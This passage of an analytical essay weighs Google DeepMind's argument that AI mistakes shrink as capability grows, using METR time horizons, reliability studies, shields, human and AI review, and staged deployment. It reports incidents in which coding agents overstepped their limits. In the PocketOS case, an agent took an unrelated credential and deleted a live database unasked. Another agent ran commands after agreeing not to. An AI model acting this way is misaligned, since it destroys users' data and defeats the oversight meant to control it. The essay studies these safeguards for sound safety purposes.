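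Correlation affects whether anyone can cope with the failures. When one clinic fails, nearby hospitals can treat its patients, and investigators can warn the other 9,999 clinics. Neither helps when all the clinics fail together, because there are no spare hospitals and the warning comes too late. The difference is especially sharp under DeepMind's definition, because harm that happens regularly can never count as severe, while the same amount of harm in a single day might. A defender of DeepMind can reply that perfect correlation is unlikely, since clinics see different patients and will not all ask the fatal question on the same day. That reply is good for advice about individual patients but weaker for systems that all react to one event, as the taxis did, or for power grids that rely on their neighbours in an emergency. A grid whose agent fails can normally import electricity from the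 grid next door, but not if that grid runs the same model and the same storm has made both agents fail.

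## Whether more capable systems make fewer harmful mistakes

Shah and colleagues' fourth premise is that AI mistakes come from missing ability or information, and so become rarer as systems improve. If this is right, two neighbouring power grids that run the same model would both become safer as the model improved.

Newer models generally make fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks. They don't necessarily cause less harm, because people give better systems more work and more important work.

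### Missing ability and missing information

A model that miscalculates chlorine concentrations lacks ability, which better training may fix. But no training would have given the waterworks system the information that its new sensor was faulty.

A more capable system could still make better use of the information it has. It might notice that the chlorine reading fell just after someone replaced the sensor, or that the reading doesn't fit the amount of chlorine already in the water, and ask a person before tripling the dose. So some mistakes that seem to come from missing information come from failing to notice that something is wrong. But if the false reading had looked completely normal, even a perfect reasoner would have had no particular reason to ask.

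An agent that asks too often can also overwhelm whoever has to answer. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars requested confirmation faster than the company could reply. A useful agent has to ask mainly when it is about to be wrong, and researchers can test this ability separately from its general skill.

Sometimes it is easier to supply the information, for example by requiring technicians to log any doubts about a new sensor where the system will read them. But someone at the waterworks has to arrange that, because AI companies can't do it through capability research.

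### More actions and higher stakes

The harm to expect from a system's errors depends on three quantities:

expected harm = number of actions × errors per action × average harm per error

Better models make errors less often, but they can also lead people to use them more and to give them tasks where each error does more harm. Suppose a hospital's AI agent handles 10,000 requests a year and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000, or ten a year. Its successor makes a dangerous error in only one of every 10,000 requests, so the hospital gives it a million requests a year. The new agent makes 100 dangerous errors a year, ten times as many as before, even though its error rate is ten times lower. Each error probably does more harm too if the old agent only drafted letters for a doctor to check and the new one sets doses itself.

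A defender of DeepMind could point out that the hospital may always have had a million requests, and that its staff used to handle 990,000 of them and made errors too. If the staff also made a dangerous error once in 1,000 requests, the hospital used to have 1,000 such errors a year and now has 100, so the new agent has made it much safer. The total number of errors rises only if the agent does work that nobody did before, such as changing a grid's settings every minute when human operators changed them every hour.

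The relevant count for severe harm is the number of actions that could cause it. That number rises when people give an agent control of a region's electricity, but not when the agent handles a million more refund requests. People are more likely to give agents that kind of control once agents have become good at smaller jobs.

OpenAI's figures on how its own researchers use agents give a rough idea of how fast error rates and use are changing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell by about 30 per cent in seven months, from 77 to 54 per cent. Median daily spending on coding agents rose by 62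 per cent between September and October. Spending is only a rough measure of how much agents do, and most unfinished research tasks harm nobody, but use seems to be growing faster than the failure rate is falling.

Outsiders can rarely make even this rough comparison. Pan and colleagues note that hardly anyone records exposure, or how much a system is used, so a count of failures doesn't give a failure rate. If reports of AI errors double in a year while use triples, the rate of reported errors has fallen, but the reports alone would suggest that AI has become less safe. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish how many systems are in use and how much they do, for example in hours of work or calls to outside software.

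### How errors add up over a long task

People also give better agents longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n steps right in a row is pⁿ. For 1,000 steps at 99.9 per cent each, that is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so an agent that is almost always right on a single step makes at least one error in 63 per cent of such tasks. The table gives the chance of an error-free run for other cases.

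| Success on each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls tenfold, it can take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of finishing without an error. If users then give it tasks ten times as long, the same share of tasks will have errors as before.

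This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their errors. If an agent errs once in 1,000 steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Such repair seems to explain much of the recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that AI models could do increasingly long tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, and had also improved at reasoning and using tools. This is good evidence for DeepMind's premise.

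However, an agent can repair only mistakes it can undo. A coding agent can rewrite a program that fails a test, but the waterworks system cannot reverse its mistake and try again.

### Success half the time and success four times in five

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task an agent can complete at a given level of reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as the length of each task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating a task's length to the chance of success. The **50 per cent time horizon** is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 per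 cent chance. Both horizons refer to human working time, and agents are usually several times faster.

According to METR's (2026) note on its statistical assumptions, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80 per cent horizon is only a little over an hour, so a user who wants it to succeed four times in five must give it tasks about eleven times shorter.

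METR's curve allows the same calculation for any probability of success p. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the gap between the two horizons implies that β is about 0.58. With that value, the formula gives a task length of around 15 seconds at 99 per cent success. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result. The 15-second figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to work that has to go right nearly every time.

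The curve is sensitive to a few surprising failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours and the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. The ratio between them shrank from eleven to a little over four, and the 99 per cent horizon would rise to about four minutes. METR also found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, since there are only about 230 of them and none is longer than 30 hours.

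Outside analysts have found further reasons to be cautious about the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

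The trend gives some support to DeepMind's position. METR says that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown in very similar ways, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If both double every four months, an elevenfold gap means that systems would become reliable at tasks of a given length about 14 months after their first impressive successes. The danger is that people will hand over those tasks before the systems are reliable.

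The horizons also test only half of the premise. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with everything the agent needs, so the horizons show whether an agent can do the work, but not what happens when somebody has left out an important fact. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than under automatic scoring.

Results from ordinary work are less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that the horizon for work inside OpenAI, measured at 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and concern different tasks and models, so they can't be compared closely with METR's. They also come with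 a warning that agents can appear to have finished a task when their work still needs substantial correction.

METR has since widened its tests and published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model on coding by automatically checking whether each program works. They have no such check for judgment, such as deciding whether an odd sensor reading is worth a phone call at night, so judgment may improve more slowly than coding.

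### Whether agents behave the same way twice

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. According to METR, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator can learn not to give an agent the tasks it always fails. Tasks with mixed results are more dangerous, because a successful trial may persuade the operator that the agent can do them reliably.

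Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this kind of difference. The group includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for treating AI as normal technology. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
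- **Robustness** is whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety**, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Twelve measures cover these dimensions. For consistency of outcome, the score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores

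(2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64. One that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, and its operator can give the tenth task to a person.

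Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail at random.

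Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models behave less consistently from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

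This result is partly due to how the score is calculated. If a model improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the improved model. Low consistency can therefore be a sign that models are partway through learning hard tasks. The score also tends to be too high when it is based on only five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

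Most models handled failing tools well, but many had trouble when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. This is a problem for a hospital or a waterworks, where staff on different shifts may phrase the same request differently.

The findings on predictability matter most when an agent lacks information, because it has to recognise that it needs help before it can ask. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But users can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and says it is 80 per cent sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. On τ-bench, recent models were generally better than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved,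 and some of the newest were worse.

The safety results give more support to DeepMind's view. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common problem. Another AI model judged the violations, which adds some uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent.

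The study also addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving on to harder ones. DeepMind could accept this answer, since it calls capability a major part of the remedy but not all of it. The study is fairly narrow, with two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, but it weakens the idea that work on capability will take care of mistakes without specific work on reliability.

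An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. If companies respond to better models by removing human review, the number of harmful errors can rise.

### Random errors and consistent errors

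An agent's inconsistency might also indicate what kind of accident to expect from future systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They use a standard result from statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 50 milligrams. One model always recommends 60, and another recommends 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Both are always wrong by 10 milligrams, so each has an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, because it gives the same wrong answer every time, while the second's is all variance, because its answers average 50. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance **error-incoherence**, which is 0 for the first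 model and 1 for the second.

To measure it, they generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question that had longer or shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. This suggests that longer tasks make agents' failures more erratic, as well as giving them more chances to fail.

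Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. If growth cuts a model's squared bias from 80 to 10 and its variance from 20 to 10, incoherence (variance's share of total error) rises from 20 to 50 per cent while random error halves. This evidence still supports DeepMind's claim that better models make fewer errors of both kinds on the same questions.

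Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This does not necessarily reverse DeepMind's ranking of misalignment above mistakes, because variance and bias do not correspond to DeepMind's categories of mistakes and misalignment. If the waterworks system were given the same false reading 30 times, it might recommend the same overdose each time, which would count as pure bias even though it is clearly a mistake in DeepMind's sense. A system that knowingly cheats on one run in ten shows variance, but DeepMind would call the cheating misalignment.

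The study also can't show how often models will pursue wrong goals, because its tests, the researchers believe, contained no serious errors in the goals set by training. They worry that where developers specify goals badly, bias will come to dominate as models improve. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals more important.

Asking a model several times and combining the answers is a simple way to reduce random error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again. The waterworks could average 32 recommendations before opening the valve, which would protect the town from an occasional wild answer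 but not from a faulty sensor.

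## Checking actions before they are carried out

A valve that caps the chlorine dose is the simplest kind of **shield**, a separate check that an AI system's action must pass before it takes effect.

### From proposal to action

The AI system first proposes an action, such as tripling the chlorine dose. A separate checker then predicts what the action would do, or works out the worst it could do. If the result stays within the limits, the equipment carries out the action. If it doesn't, the checker may alter the action, for example by cutting the dose to the highest safe level, or it may reject the action and switch to a safe fallback, such as last night's dose.

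The AI system has to choose among thousands of possible settings, while the checker only has to test whether the chosen one is acceptable, which is a much easier task. The checker can therefore be a short program that engineers understand completely, even if nobody understands the model whose actions it checks.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system for cooling data centres, which Gamble and Gao described for DeepMind in 2018. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient combination that met safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits the data centre's operators had written. The building's own control system then checked them again before changing anything. Operators could take back control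 at any time, and conventional control rules served as a fallback. The operators also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, giving up some energy savings for a wider margin of safety.

Cooling suits a shield unusually well. Engineers can define a safe state in numbers, such as a maximum temperature, and sensors can measure how close the building is to it. A large building warms slowly enough to leave time for checking, and operators already know how to cool it without AI. A shield is much weaker if any of these conditions is missing. Without a definition of safety, the checker has nothing to compare an action with, and if a sensor reading is wrong, it may approve a dangerous action. A check is useless if the danger develops before it finishes. Rejecting an action doesn't help if doing nothing is just as dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft heading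 towards a hill.

The fallback also has to work in time. Suppose the town's water must never contain more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the fallback is to shut the valve. Chlorine already in the pipe will raise the level by another 0.5 milligrams after the valve closes. If the checker waits until the level reaches 4, the level will end up at 4.5, so the checker has to act at 3.5. A shield therefore has to block some actions whose immediate results are harmless, because the fallback might not be able to prevent harm afterwards.

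### The transmission line that needs maintenance

The obvious shield for the grid agent is a limit on the current in each transmission line. Suppose engineers have rated a line at 1,000 amps, and the agent, which has no data showing that the line needs maintenance, tries to send 900. The checker approves the action because 900 is below the limit.

However, one of the line's joints has corroded, and maintenance that would have replaced it is overdue. The heat that a joint produces depends on the current and on the joint's resistance:

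heat = current² × resistance

If corrosion has doubled the resistance, the joint produces 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 times as much heat at 900 amps as a sound joint would at the full 1,000 amps. The line burns out even though the shield worked as designed. The highest safe current is now 1,000/√2, or about 707 amps, so the shield prevents the burnout only if its limit for the line is no higher than that.

The checker may lack the same fact as the agent. If they read the same records and nobody has recorded the overdue maintenance, the second check adds very little. A shield is therefore better at catching bad judgment than at making up for missing information, although DeepMind's main example of a mistake involves missing information.

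Engineers can still give the checker information that the agent doesn't have. The maintenance department's software could lower a line's rating whenever an inspection is overdue. A temperature sensor on the joint would detect the heat whatever its cause, but every joint that might corrode would need one. The grid company could also limit every line to 70 per cent of its rating. That would protect this line even if nobody knew about the corrosion, but it would leave nearly a third of the grid's rated capacity unused.

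The shield also needs a model of the whole network, rather than a separate check for each line. If it blocks an action that would send 900 amps down one line, the electricity has to take other routes, which may overload them, or some customers lose their supply. Modelling the whole network makes the shield more complicated, and so harder to verify.

### When nobody can define "safe"

Temperature and current have physical limits that engineers can measure, but much of the work that agents do on computers has no such limits. A command to delete a database may remove an old test copy, while the same command with a different database name could destroy a business. A rule against all deletions would stop a lot of routine work, and a rule against only harmful ones would require the checker to know who depends on the data, which may not be written down anywhere.

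Software engineers can partly avoid this problem by taking precautions that do not require a general definition of "safe". They can restrict what an agent can change, require a person to confirm certain commands, or delay commands so that somebody can cancel them. They also keep backups in case these measures fail.

### The PocketOS deletion

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Much of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. He gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

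The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live service, when it found a mismatch in some login credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

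To do this the agent needed a token, a string of characters that programs use like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database without requiring confirmation, which by Crane's account took nine seconds.

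When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation.

The recent backups had disappeared too. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation's warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He restored the service from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

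Railway eventually recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab says the company keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. The command had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable but had not affected the off-site ones. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway restored the data from these in about an hour. That presumably counts only the restoration, since Crane had already waited more than 30 hours for an answer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

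Some earlier reports describe a worse outcome. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. The machine-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions significant data loss. Anyone rating the severity of AI errors from these records would treat the loss as permanent, although Railway reversed it within days.

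### Bad permissions or a bad agent

The deletion could have happened without AI. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a similar accident on 13 April, 11 days earlier, and does not mention an AI agent. Two volumes attached to the same database were causing an error. The customer deleted the one that held the live data, using the same command that Cursor's agent later used. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, whereas customers who used Railway's website had 48 hours to undo a deletion.

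PocketOS also made it easier for the agent to do damage. *Empty Pockets*, an essay on the software-blunder website The Daily WTF, criticises the company for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it and for relying on a single provider for both its data and its recent backups.

It is less clear whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane claims that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project, or one environment within it, but concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. The Daily WTF's writer created tokens and found that even the narrowest kind allowed any action within its environment. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But if PocketOS wanted to change the web addresses of its live service, even the narrowest suitable token could have deleted the live data.

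All this makes the incident look like an ordinary failure of permissions and backups, but the agent also behaved badly. When it ran into a problem, it took a credential from an unrelated file, used it for a purpose its owner never intended, and made an irreversible change that nobody had requested. A human contractor who did the same would probably be fired, however careless the client had been with its passwords. Abdelwahab thinks that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

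Both main witnesses have an interest in the story. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab was defending Railway's product. They agree on the command and the token's excessive access, and that nobody told the agent to delete a database. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. As The Daily WTF points out, a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text based on the conversation so far. The agent's rules were part of that conversation, so it could list the ones it had broken without revealing why it broke them. It may well have believed that it was deleting a staging volume, but its explanation doesn't prove that.

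One of the rules it listed was also narrower than most reports suggest. As Crane quotes it, the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A person would understand that the rule was also meant to cover deleting a database, but a checker that enforced its exact wording would have let the command through.

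The incident supports DeepMind's claim that familiar precautions can contain AI mistakes. A token with less access would have blocked the command, and separate backups eventually saved the data. But neither PocketOS nor Railway had limited the token's access, although both were using agents or encouraging their use. Better permissions also would not have made the agent less likely to look for a way around an obstacle, which could lead it to another gap.

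### Whether the deletion was a mistake

The deletion was at least partly a mistake by DeepMind's definition. Crane didn't want the harm or ask for it, and a single command is a short sequence of outputs. If the agent believed the volume belonged to staging, it did not know it would destroy live data. The fact it got wrong was about Railway's systems rather than the model, so the reason for the harm was extrinsic.

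On the other hand, the agent's willingness to borrow a credential and delete something without asking came from the model and its training. A probe of its internal activity might have detected that the deletion went beyond the user's request. DeepMind would count harm from this cause as misalignment, even if the agent meant well. Neither cause would have been enough alone, because the overreach would have done little damage if the agent had been right about the volume, and Crane could have corrected its belief if it had asked first.

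Shah and colleagues suggest handling such mixtures with the measures for each area involved. For PocketOS, one measure would have covered both areas, since a token without permission to delete live data prevents deletion whether the cause is a false belief or overreach.

### Delays and backups

Railway has since changed its system so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, however it was requested. It also delays deleting the backups. This works as a shield even though it doesn't check whether a deletion is sensible. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, but the agent used a route that bypassed the delay. A shield protects only against actions that pass through it, so engineers have to find every route an agent could use.

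Giving an agent a limited set of tools prevents many harmful actions, but if one of those tools can delete a volume, the agent can still delete the wrong one. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent can't go rogue if it connects through Railway's own AI interface. He reasons that the interface offers only a specific set of tools.

A delay is useful only if somebody notices the error before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, because a missing database is hard to overlook. If an agent had added a small error to every customer's bill, PocketOS might not have noticed for months, and by then the error would be in the recent backups too. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a customer's records to a stranger.

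Besides the PocketOS case, HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions another deletion blamed on Claude earlier in 2026, which erased a developer's live system and two and a half years of records. Crane lists several more cases involving Cursor. Without a count of the agents doing similar work, these cases don't show how often such deletions happen.

It can also be hard to find out whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026, the edited season of a Swedish television programme, *The Challenge*, disappeared about five weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss but denied that AI was to blame.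 Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the loss to "the human factor" (Utley, 2026, *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*). The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. According to Infostart's Hungarian report, *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), TV4 considered the failure of the backup system the biggest problem. An AI agent's involvement is unconfirmed, but a working backup would have saved the edit either way.

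### Asking a person to approve

After losing his database, Crane called for destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. An essay in The Daily WTF gives reasons to doubt this proposal. Most hosting companies don't ask for confirmation of commands sent by programs, because they assume that anyone with the right credentials means what they request. Many of those programs run automatically, with nobody present to answer. The essay recommends limiting the credentials instead.

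Whether a confirmation prevents a mistake also depends on what the person can see. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't indicate that it was live. Anyone who saw only the command would have had no good reason to refuse it. A warning that the volume held the live database would probably have stopped the deletion. It might not have helped the customer on Railway's forum, because both of that customer's volumes were attached to the live database and would have triggered much the same warning.

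The person could ask the agent what the command will do. As part of their approach to misalignment, Shah and colleagues suggest asking a system about the main side effects of its plans. This can work when the system knows about a side effect. But if the PocketOS agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, its honest answer would have been wrong and might have made Crane more willing to approve the command.

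People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when they know enough to correct it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. The study concerned medical images rather than computer commands, so the exact figures will not apply to people who supervise agents. Still, these radiologists were judging one case at a time within their own profession, which is easier than reading hundreds of technical commands a day.

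Sometimes a person doesn't have time to check every action an agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to check, checking one day's actions takes almost 28 hours. Users look for ways to avoid this. According to The Daily WTF, Cursor asks for approval before using tools from other companies, but users can put a tool on a list that removes the requirement. The essay assumes, without giving evidence, that PocketOS had switched off such protections. Approval systems can also malfunction. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed a failure of this kind to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

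### Asking another AI system to approve

Shah and colleagues plan to use AI as well as human overseers to supervise very powerful systems. They think supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities move further beyond its supervisor's, especially when the system works at machine scale and speed.

An AI reviewer can read every command without getting tired and look up facts that a busy person would skip, such as which service uses a particular volume. Such a lookup could have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the reviewer had had access to Railway's records. It would not have protected the waterworks from the faulty sensor, because the technician's doubts were not in any record. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent may also miss the same mistakes.

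Even a very accurate reviewer will produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one of the agent's 10,000 daily actions is harmful. A reviewer that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 101 actions a day, of which only one is harmful. The company then has to decide what to do with the flagged actions.

If the company blocks them all automatically, it stops 99 per cent of the harmful actions but also about 100 legitimate ones a day, and its staff may soon want to turn the reviewer off. If it sends them to a person instead, checking them takes about 17 minutes rather than 28 hours. But that person will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and may get used to approving them. If the person recognises only half of the harmful actions that the reviewer flags, the two checks together stop

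0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

or just under half of all harmful actions. The human check has then removed half of the protection that automatic blocking would have provided.

The company can improve on this by asking for human approval only when an action can't be undone. Most of a coding agent's actions are easy to reverse, so there might be only a few requests a week, and people would be more likely to read them properly. They would also have time to investigate, because deleting an old volume can usually wait a few days. But a grid agent that has to reroute power within seconds can't wait for approval, so its engineers have to set the limits in advance and update them as the lines wear out.

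## Deploying in stages

An engineer who must set a grid agent's limits in advance can start with very tight ones and loosen them as the agent performs reliably. Shah and colleagues recommend this approach, called **staged deployment**, as one measure against severe harm from mistakes. They want developers to make a system as robust as they can, then test it in many settings, raising the stakes as people find and fix faults.

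### How a staged release works

Suppose a company wants an agent to run a regional power grid. For three months the agent only recommends settings, and human operators decide whether to use them. It then controls the supply to one small town, where the worst it can do is cut off a few thousand homes. If that goes well, the company extends the agent's control to a city, and eventually to the region.

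During each stage, somebody has to look for faults, including those that happened to do no harm. The company also needs criteria for moving to the next stage, such as 30,000 switching decisions without an unsafe one, over a period that includes at least one storm. It should write these down before the stage begins, because by the end it will have spent a lot of money and its managers will want to go ahead. Operators must also be able to return to the old control program within minutes if the agent misbehaves, so that program has to stay installed and the operators have to practise switching to it.

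The damage from a fault depends on how widely the system is in use and how quickly people stop it:

number of failures = uses per hour × failures per use × hours until rollback

Suppose people use a service a million times an hour, a fault causes one use in 100 to fail, and engineers take five hours to withdraw the service. There would be 50,000 failures. If the engineers had released the service to only 1 per cent of users and withdrawn it after an hour, there would have been 100.

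Staging works much better for common faults than for rare ones. The table gives the chance that a fault appears at least once during a stage, assuming that uses are independent.

| How often the fault occurs | 10,000 uses | 1 million uses | 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
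| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

A fault that appears still has to be noticed, so these figures are the best that monitoring could do.

### The CrowdStrike update

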